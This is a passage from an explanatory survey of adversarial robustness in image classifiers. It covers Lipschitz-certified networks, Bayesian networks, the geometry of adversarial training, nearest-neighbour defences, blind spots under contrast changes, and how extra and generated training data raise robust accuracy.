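The theorem about ReLU networks concerns inputs that move away without limit, but images lie in a bounded cube, and an attacker with the usual budget can move one by at most 1.74. Low confidence far from the data also doesn't prevent adversarial examples. We can take any network that an attacker can fool and multiply all its scores by a factor that is 1 within a distance of 2 of every real image and falls smoothly to zero further out. The new network gives every class the same probability far from the data, as an RBF network does. But its outputs are unchanged within the distance an attacker can move an image, so every adversarial example still works. A design has to constrain the network close to the data to rule them out.

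### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function F is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L · d. This limit applies in every direction, including those in which the training data never varies. The random weights that Melamed and colleagues identified can remain in an L-Lipschitz network, but they cannot make the output change by more than the limit.

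Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this leads to a guarantee. Let the margin be the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. For a given total change in the scores, the gap closes fastest when the leader falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts, so moving the input by d closes it by at most √2 · L · d. The answer therefore cannot change within an L2 distance of

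margin / (L√2).

This distance is called a certificate. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the network. If L is correct, no future attack can change the network's prediction by moving the input less than this distance.

Almost all conventional networks have a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually unknown and large. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for the whole network, which for 50 layers that can each double a distance is 2^50, or about 10^15. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a conventional ResNet-56's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was guaranteed to keep its prediction within a distance of about 0.24.

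To get L = 1, designers usually build every layer from matrices that never stretch a distance. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve lengths. Some methods penalise departures from orthogonality during training, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that they are. Others compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix, or use an optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices. Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no Lipschitz constant in their standard form.

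The network must also learn large margins. One method, GloRo, adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever the margin is too small for the desired certificate. This class flags inputs close to a decision boundary, unlike Rashid and colleagues' extra class, which is for inputs far from the training data.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the most accurate networks of this kind so far. They replace convolutions with length-preserving shifts of the internal signals to neighbouring positions. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of two earlier designs. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated L2 distance.

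| Design | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra training images, the best ordinary accuracy is about ten percentage points below that of a conventional network. Training on generated images closes most of this gap. Aiming for larger certificates lowers ordinary accuracy. Among the networks trained without extra data, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 but the lowest ordinary accuracy.

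The certified distances are small. An L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14, is less than one brightness step per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. An L2 certificate would have to reach 1.74, about twelve times as far, to cover every attack at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Certified accuracy is not directly comparable with accuracy measured under attack, because the first is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound.

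High certified accuracy is harder to achieve on larger photographs. On ImageNet, a network with two billion weights had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a distance of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained one for a distance of 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy to 22.4%. The previous best certified accuracy at that distance in their comparison was 14.2%.

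The constraint may not limit accuracy. If every image in one class is at least 2r from every image in another, some function with L = 1 separates the two classes with a certificate of r at every image. Brau and colleagues report proofs that suitable networks with a single output can approximate any such function. For two well-separated classes, the difficulty is therefore finding the function from limited data. No comparable proof exists for networks with several outputs.

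A certificate can also be wrong because of flaws in the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A more general risk comes from a common method for estimating how far a layer can stretch its input. The method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified distances too large.

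A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's scores can change per unit of distance, but not how far an input can be from the training data, so a ReLU network with such a bound still becomes certain far enough away. A certificate based on the bound guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer, but the answer can still be wrong, as when the network confidently labels an image of noise "cat".

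### Idealised Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network could in principle make reliable predictions near the training data and uncertain ones elsewhere. It averages the predictions of networks with different weights, giving more influence to weights that are more plausible given the training data. These networks agree near the data but can disagree far from it. If half assign a probability of 100% to an image being a cat and half assign 0%, the average is 50%. So even ReLU networks that are each confident far from the data can give an uncertain average, provided they predict different classes.

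Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that such a network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. It must capture all the invariances of the data, which are changes that never alter the correct label, such as moving an object within a photograph. It must also be uncertain everywhere except near the training points and their transformed versions.

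The proof uses the continuity of the network's output. The network predicts the correct label with certainty at each training point, so it still predicts that label with high confidence within some small ball around the point. Inputs inside a ball are classified correctly, and those outside all the balls get low-confidence predictions. Gal and Smith count a misclassified input as adversarial only if the network's prediction is confident, so neither kind of input qualifies.

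Invariances built into the architecture keep a network from rejecting every input it has not seen. On Gilmer and colleagues' dataset of two concentric spheres, a rotation-invariant network needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both correctly. Nobody can list the corresponding invariances for photographs.

The second condition assumes most of the theorem's conclusion, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown such a network exists. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls, so an attacker might be able to make the network unsure about any photograph by changing it slightly. Such a change would not count as an adversarial example here, but it could still make the classifier useless. Their proof also covers other models that meet the two conditions, and they suggest RBF networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers as candidates.

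One experiment used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample plausible weights, for a Bayesian network on artificial images of three digits. With each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.2, an attack changed the label of 32% of images for the Bayesian network and 97% for a conventional one. The Bayesian network was far less stable under random noise of the same size, which changed 23% of its labels and 3% of the conventional network's.

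Later tests contradict the encouraging part of this result. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested Bayesian networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, including some trained with HMC, and defeated all of them with simple PGD attacks. They traced several earlier claims of robustness, including one in a separate 2018 paper by Smith and Gal, to errors in the code. They also stress that an attack should target the averaged prediction, whereas Gal and Smith's attack used a newly sampled network for each gradient, which may have weakened it.

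Gal and Smith's second condition appears to fail close to the data. Feng and colleagues found that attacks designed only to change the label also escaped detection, so the networks were not reliably uncertain about the altered images. Attackers could also make the networks reject ordinary images as unfamiliar.

Averaging over sampled networks may not be enough to prevent extreme probabilities far from the data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several two-class classifiers on unfamiliar inputs. All the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities, while a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that compares each input with the training points, stayed near 50%. The paper suggests that the ReLU units themselves may be responsible, which would follow from Hein and colleagues' theorem if the sampled networks mostly favour the same class.

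## How much of the empty space does adversarial training cover?

Adversarial training adds perturbed copies of the training images, which fill a tiny fraction, by volume, of the space that ordinary training leaves empty. For a dataset like CIFAR-10, they may fill less than one part in 10^22 of the region where a robust network has to classify correctly. Yet adversarially trained networks also resist many attacks on new images, so they must classify correctly in some regions their training didn't cover.

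### The training procedure

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this loss with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

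Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so they approximated it with PGD. For each CIFAR-10 image in a training batch, the procedure was:

1. Start from a random point within 8 brightness steps of the image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each of the 3,072 pixel values, and move every value by 2 brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original back to that limit.
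4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, keeping the original label.

Each update therefore takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

Step 5 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a ReLU network, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with almost the same loss, which suggests that a single search usually comes close to the worst perturbation that gradient-based attacks can find.

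The MNIST network labelled 89.3% of images correctly under attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Later networks have far exceeded the 45.8%.

How much adversarial training covers depends heavily on how well it searches for perturbations. The same CIFAR-10 network, when trained with perturbations from a single large step, classified 95.1% of images correctly under single-step attacks and 0% under PGD. Both attacks stay within the same distance of the image, so even this close to the data, a network may learn to resist only the perturbations found during training.

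### Balls around images and a tube around the manifold

Adversarial training constrains the network within a ball of radius ε around each training image. Robustness requires correct answers within ε of every image that could occur, which is the tube around the data manifold. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the two volumes. Let d be the ambient dimension, k the intrinsic dimension, n the number of training images and V the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. For L2 perturbations, the share of the tube inside the balls is at most

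n · (ε^k / V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial, so that Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers. The bound divides the combined volume of n balls, assuming that none overlap, by a lower limit on the volume of the tube. That lower limit is V times the volume of a ball in the d − k directions perpendicular to the manifold. The budget also has to be small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself where the manifold bends.

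For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and n is 50,000. Suppose k is 20 and V, which nobody knows, is ε^20, the volume of a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length ε. The two Γ terms give 1526!/1536!, or about 1.4 × 10^-32. Multiplying by π^10 (about 94,000) and by 50,000 gives a share of 6.6 × 10^-23. The true volume is probably larger, which would make the share smaller. A manifold twice as long in each of its 20 directions would reduce the share by a factor of a million.

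The share is this small because of the directions perpendicular to the manifold, not because the images are too sparse along it. In this example, the parts of the balls that lie in the manifold together have about 1,290 times its volume, so the balls could cover every real image and still miss almost all of the tube. With 3,052 perpendicular directions, nearly all the tube's volume lies at its outer edge, and the average point in the tube is 0.9997ε from the manifold. By Pythagoras's theorem, a ball of radius ε reaches a point at that distance only if the ball's centre is within 0.026ε of the place on the manifold closest to the point. Filling the whole tube would take at least 7.6 × 10^26 balls.

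This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the balls and the tube have the same radius. If the training budget were 1.5 times the attacker's budget, a training image would only need to be within 1.12 ε of the nearest point on the manifold, and the 50,000 balls would have more than enough volume to cover the tube. This works only if the classes are far enough apart that the larger balls don't overlap, and larger budgets can reduce ordinary accuracy. The figure of 10^-22 therefore describes how little of the tube the training constrains directly, and doesn't predict how often the network will be wrong in the tube.

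Theorems about adversarial training on finite datasets can also require very dense data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that the learned decision region comes within a constant times the budget ε of the correct one, but the proof requires enough data to sample every ball of radius about ε² well. When ε is small, that radius is much smaller than ε.

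### Why nearest neighbours can need fewer examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. An example's *Voronoi cell* is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other example. If the examples lie densely along a manifold, their cells are narrow along the manifold and long in the perpendicular directions. This shape fits the tube much better than a ball does.

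Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated the advantage for two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, one for each class, that are 2 apart. An attacker can move any point on a sheet by up to ε, which is less than 1. If every point on a sheet is within δ of a training example, a point that the attacker moves straight off the sheet is at most √(ε² + δ²) from an example of its own class.

- An idealised version of adversarial training is correct within a distance of 1 of each example and may give any answer elsewhere. It needs √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²).
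- The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs the moved point to be closer to its own class. The other sheet is at least 2 − ε away, so δ can be as large as 2√(1 − ε).

The number of examples needed to cover a sheet grows as (1/δ)^k. The idealised adversarial training therefore needs (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many examples, which is always more than 2^(k/2). With k = 20, that is more than 1,024 times as many, and about 18,000 times at ε = 0.5. The codimension does not affect this ratio, because the balls here have radius 1, so they are larger than the tube.

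The example assumes that the classes never overlap. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied inputs that could belong to either of two classes. As the training set grows, examples of both classes appear arbitrarily close to such an input, so a tiny change to the input can change the class of its nearest neighbour. They proved that a vote among a fixed number of neighbours doesn't help. A vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if the number of neighbours grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of training examples, but for CIFAR-10 this expression is about 41,000, most of the training set. They therefore proposed removing training examples that lie close to examples of the other class and then using a single neighbour. In tests on three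 datasets, this roughly matched or beat ordinary nearest neighbours and nearest neighbours with adversarial training.

### Experiments with sheets and digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of codimension with two parallel 20-by-20 squares, set 2 apart, in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions. They used PGD to train a small network on 450 examples, arranged in a grid so that every point on the squares was within distance 1 of an example. As the codimension rose, smaller perturbations were enough to fool the network, while a nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors. Training on 6,498 examples made the network more robust, but it still did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier did with 450 examples.

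The network may have failed not only because of the empty space between the balls, but also because the training search missed adversarial examples inside them. In a two-dimensional version of the problem, adversarial training made the loss almost flat near the data. The PGD attack took smaller steps where the loss was flatter, so it produced weak perturbations. Attacks that ignored the size of the gradient were more successful.

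They also compared the methods on MNIST. When they attacked Mądry and colleagues' network with a budget of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 0%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled 78% of the same altered images correctly. That 78% is not the classifier's robust accuracy, because an attacker with that budget can turn every pixel mid-grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance. An attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers did fool this one, by moving each image away from neighbours of the right class and towards neighbours of other classes.

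The images from that attack had started to look like the wrong digits. Mądry and colleagues' network still gave the original labels, and it classified one image as a 0 with 91% confidence when most people would read it as an 8. On such images, the nearest-neighbour classifier's answer is arguably better, even though it counts as a mistake.

### Training within Voronoi cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, tried to give neural networks the same advantage. During training, their search moves an image step by step in the direction that raises the loss. It stops when the next step would bring the image closer to a training example of another class than to its starting point. To save time, it checks only the 10 nearest examples in each of the other classes. The method needs no fixed limit on how far the image can move, because the search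 can go further where the classes are further apart.

The table compares it with standard adversarial training. Each figure is the average accuracy under attack over a range of budgets starting from zero.

| Dataset | Standard | Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|
| Two sheets, codimension 10 | 94% | 99% |
| Two sheets, codimension 500 | 87% | 92% |
| MNIST | 67% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 29% |

With standard training at codimension 500, the network averaged a surprisingly good 87%, even though the balls around the 450 training examples cover at most about 0.7% of the tube. The test points were at the centres of the grid squares, each exactly 1 away from the nearest training examples, so any perturbation straight off the sheet immediately leaves all the balls.

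This is good evidence against assuming that anything could happen in the uncovered space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* argues that adversarial examples will remain if the method "behaves arbitrarily" outside the balls, but a network with 100 hidden units doesn't have that much freedom. If its boundary runs between the two sheets near every training example, it will probably run between them in the gaps too.

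On MNIST, the Voronoi method looks best at large budgets. At a budget of 0.4, its network had an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained only for perturbations up to 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the standard method with a budget of 0.4 and trained for longer, its average accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. These two changes therefore account for about two-thirds of the Voronoi method's improvement in average accuracy. All of these figures come from only two gradient attacks, so stronger attacks could lower them.

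On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness to large perturbations but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, so it gave no overall improvement. A likely reason is that the distance between images in pixel values is a poor guide to what they show, as *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* points out. A photograph of a cat may be closer to one of a dog against a similar background than to most other cats. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then mislabel the cat even without an attack, and a Voronoi cell could include images from another class. The theorems guarantee robustness only when the training examples are closely spaced relative to the distance between classes, and 50,000 photographs are far too few for that if the manifold has 20 dimensions.

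### Are images far from the training data easier to attack?

The volume argument concerns directions off the manifold, but there are also gaps along it. A network can be robust around its training images and less robust around new ones. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls the difference in loss under attack between training and new images the robust generalisation gap, and proves that overfitting the unperturbed training data creates one. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues studied whether attacks succeed more often on test images further from the training set.

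Because pixel distance works poorly, they compared images by their activations in a late layer of a trained network, averaging the L2 distance from each test image to its five nearest training images. Attack success rose with this distance on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of German traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 pattern was similar with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

The table shows their overall results for adversarially trained networks. Success rates cover only images the network classified correctly before the attack, and distances are scaled so they can be compared across datasets.

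| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Average distance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.42 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.40 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.67 | 37.9% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is probably too low. Mądry and colleagues' PGD attack reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, so it succeeded on about 48% of the correctly classified images.

We can learn little about the effect of distance by comparing the three datasets. The budgets differ by a factor of almost ten, and Fashion-MNIST's test images are slightly further from their training set than MNIST's but harder to attack. However, a second measure, which compares the overall distributions of training and test images, puts the datasets in the expected order.

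The trend within each dataset is better evidence, but it has another possible explanation. A badly written 4 may be far from the training examples and also look like a 9, so it would be easy to attack even if distance had no effect. Measuring distance with a network's own activations makes this explanation more likely, since images that are hard to classify may also produce unusual activations. A better test would compare images that are equally easy to classify but at different distances from the training set.

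### Changing the contrast

Zhang and colleagues also looked for blind spots directly by changing the contrast and brightness of the test images. With pixel values running from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced each value x with αx + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. People can still read the altered digits easily, and the MNIST network's accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%. But with α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, attacks succeeded on 99.95% of images, up from 9.7%. The researchers concluded that the changes had moved the images into regions the training data did not cover.

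Part of the increase comes from keeping the perturbation budget fixed. Reducing the contrast by 10% reduces the difference between a digit and its background by 10%, so the same perturbation is relatively larger. With α = 0.9 and no brightness shift, attacks within the original budget of 0.3 succeeded 75.2% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the budget down to 0.27 as well, the success rate fell to 15.2%, not far above the original 9.7%.

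But scaling the budget doesn't remove the effect of larger changes. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, attacks still succeeded on 82.45% of images within the scaled budget of 0.21. The highest value that a background pixel can reach accounts for most of the pattern. Lowering the contrast turns the black background grey, even when β is 0. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel rises to 0.5(1 − α) + β, and the attacker can then raise it by the full budget. The table orders the results by this highest value.

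| Contrast α | Shift β | Budget | Highest background value | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.85% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

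The other four combinations they tested fit the same order. Their results for an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's certified defence also fit it, with attack success rising from 2.15% to 86.35%.

During training, the background never rose above 0.30. The contrast change and the attack together push it past that limit, and the network fails soon afterwards. It fails in the same way on unaltered digits when the attacker has a larger budget. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured this design's accuracy at 2.6% with a budget of 0.4. The weakness is real, since the altered digits are still valid images that a robust network should handle. But it is mostly the known weakness just beyond the training budget, because the contrast change has already raised the background part of the way to the limit.

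### Fixed thresholds in the MNIST network

The failure is probably so abrupt because the network relies on fixed brightness thresholds. Mądry and colleagues inspected two robust MNIST networks, including the one that Zhang and colleagues later attacked. The first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. If that threshold is a little above 0.3, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past it, but can easily do so if the background starts at 0.05 or 0.1.

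Rounding each pixel to black or white suits MNIST unusually well because almost all its pixels are already close to one or the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy model that becomes robust to changes of up to about 0.5 through this rounding alone. Such a model also keeps its answer after some changes that would lead people to say the digit is different. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adding a thresholding layer, with no other change to the architecture or training algorithm, made MNIST networks nearly as robust to changes of up to 0.1 as the best then known.

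Thresholds do not fully explain robustness, even on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD attacks succeeded on every test image. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) also found many thresholding filters in the first layers of other robust models.

Zhang and colleagues measured the altered images as barely further from the training set than the originals. They present this as a problem for detecting blind spots, but it also means that the measured distance can't explain why the attacks became so much more successful. The measure may not capture the change, since a network that applies thresholds discards small differences in brightness. The change is large in pixel space, where reducing the contrast to 0.7 moves almost every pixel by about 0.15, an L2 distance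 of about 4.2.

In that sense, training data was missing. MNIST has no digits on a uniform grey background, so nothing in training discouraged the network from using fixed thresholds. But this gap lies along one or two simple directions, and varying the contrast and brightness of the training images might well fill it. Zhang and colleagues accept that such changes may remove some blind spots, but argue that nobody can list every possible variation in complex images. That claim is plausible for photographs, but altering the contrast of digits does not test it.

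Other studies have found that robustness depends on the kind of data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the robustness of adversarially trained networks changes when images are transformed in ways that preserve their meaning. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested programs that identify manipulated videos of faces, using two collections of videos. Adversarial training gave detectors limited protection on the collection they had not trained on, and in some of the cases with the greatest mismatch it appeared to make them easier to fool. The new videos differ from the training data in many ways at once, so this result supports the idea of blind spots better than the contrast experiment does.

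## How much protection does adversarial training give, and does more data increase it?

Adversarial training has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 75% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A large part of the progress since 2017 came from extra training images, including images that a generator made from the original 50,000. Adding more images now helps less, though, and the protection is weaker against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

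### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with conventional networks. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
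| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading network misclassifies about 6% of the test images without an attack, and an attack makes it misclassify another 18%. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records are about two years old.

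In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% at the same budget, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%.

The latest improvement on the leaderboard came from a change to the networks rather than from more data. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added to the leading networks an operation that suppresses small variations of the internal signals around their averages. These variations matter little for ordinary accuracy, but adversarial perturbations depend heavily on them. The change raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. Suppressing small variations may also weaken the gradients that most attacks follow, so an attack designed for these networks might undo some of the gain.

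### How AutoAttack measures robustness

All these figures come from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each test image. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that depends on the relative sizes of the class scores, so that it still works when a network is extremely confident;
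- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. A fifth attack could still succeed, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A stronger test can give a much lower robust accuracy than a weaker one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% against their own PGD attack and only slightly less, 44.04%, on RobustBench. But four other defences on the 2020 leaderboard, all published in 2019 or 2020, scored below 2%. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, tested more than 50 defended networks and often found that earlier evaluations had overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

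For the L-infinity norm, newer attacks improve on AutoAttack only slightly. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger pool of attacks on 30 robust networks and added up the accuracy each network lost over all budgets. Compared with the best result from the whole pool, AutoAttack found at least 98% of the loss on every network in the L-infinity norm, but only 94% on one network in the L2 norm. The choice of budget affects comparisons between networks more than the choice of attack does. When they varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places in the ranking.

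### Why robust learning can need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues proved that a task can be easy to learn from very few examples and still need many more for robustness. Their inputs have d coordinates and belong to one of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is

x = yθ + noise

where θ is a fixed vector with coordinates of about 1 in size, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The classifier doesn't know θ. It can estimate θ by averaging the training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. It then labels a new input by the sign of w · x, where w is that average.

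With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and σ at 4.8, a single training example is enough for an error rate of about 1%, because the classifier combines thousands of weak clues. If an attacker can change every coordinate by 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the two class averages, the error rate rises to about 99%. Bringing the error rate under attack down to 1% takes about 14 examples. With 150,528 coordinates, as in an ImageNet photograph, and σ raised to 12.9 so that one example is still enough without an attack, reaching 1% under attack takes about 50 examples.

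The difference comes from errors in the weights. After one example, each weight is off by about 4.8, while the signal it should capture has a size of only 1. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel out, but an attack makes them all add up. Averaging n examples divides the errors by √n, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows with σ². One example is enough for ordinary accuracy if σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), and at that noise level σ² is proportional to √d.

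Schmidt and colleagues showed that averaging needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor. This limit also applies to adversarial training, which is a learning algorithm.

This shortage of data is different from the one in the missing-data explanation. The noise varies equally in all d directions, so there is no off-manifold region, and the classifier is fragile because it has estimated θ badly. Photographs are not two clouds of noise, so √d does not estimate how many more photographs a network needs. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the gap disappears when coordinates are essentially black or white and the classifier first applies a threshold. Such a classifier can be robust after very few examples, which fits with MNIST being unusually easy.

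### Repeating the same images stops helping

Experiments on photographs soon suggested that the training sets had too few images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked accuracy on attacked images through long training runs. It kept rising on the training images, but on test images it peaked and then fell, usually soon after the first reduction in the step size. They called this *robust overfitting*. It's surprising because training a conventional network for much longer than necessary usually does little harm to its test accuracy.

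They found that stopping training at the peak worked about as well as most refinements to adversarial training published since Mądry and colleagues' method. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' smaller one. Stopping early avoids the damage from further training but doesn't add the information that the training set lacks.

### Where the extra images came from

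Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, selected 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a much larger collection, labelled them with a conventional network, and added them to CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. They also proved that unlabelled examples can close the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained the same large architecture with and without extra photographs. The extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and ordinary accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and part of that loss therefore seems to be due to a shortage of images.

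In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the extra photographs with up to 100 million images from a diffusion model. They trained the generator on only the original 50,000 images, yet the result was about as good as with real photographs. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) then used a better diffusion model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) increased the number of generated images to 300 million.

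| Training data beyond CIFAR-10 | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Rice and colleagues) | 2020 | 53.42% |
| None (Gowal, Qin and colleagues) | 2020 | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | 2019 | 59.53% |
| Extra photographs (Gowal, Qin and colleagues) | 2020 | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million better generated images (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 2023 | 70.69% |
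| 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 73.71% |

The networks and training methods also changed from row to row, so the table overstates the effect of data alone.

### Do generated images fill gaps or constrain the space outside?

A generated image is meant to look like a photograph, so it fills a sampling gap within the real distribution. It constrains the model outside that distribution only because adversarial training then perturbs the image, which covers a small ball around it. Stutz and colleagues' experiments show why the perturbation matters. Without adversarial training, larger training sets reduced on-manifold errors but hardly changed the success of ordinary attacks.

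Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10, the balls around 300 million images would fill less than one part in 10^18 of the tube around the data manifold. Robust accuracy still rose by more than 15 percentage points, so the gain can't come from filling the tube. The network must be learning a rule from the perturbed images that also holds between them.

The effect of image quality also suggests that filling gaps is what matters. Bartoldson and colleagues made seven sets of generated images, from crude to nearly photographic, by varying the generator and the number of steps it took. If images slightly off the manifold were useful because they constrained the space outside it, the crude sets should have had some advantage. Training on them gave worse results, and adding more of them helped less. (Crude images may also have unreliable labels, which would hurt training for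 a different reason.)

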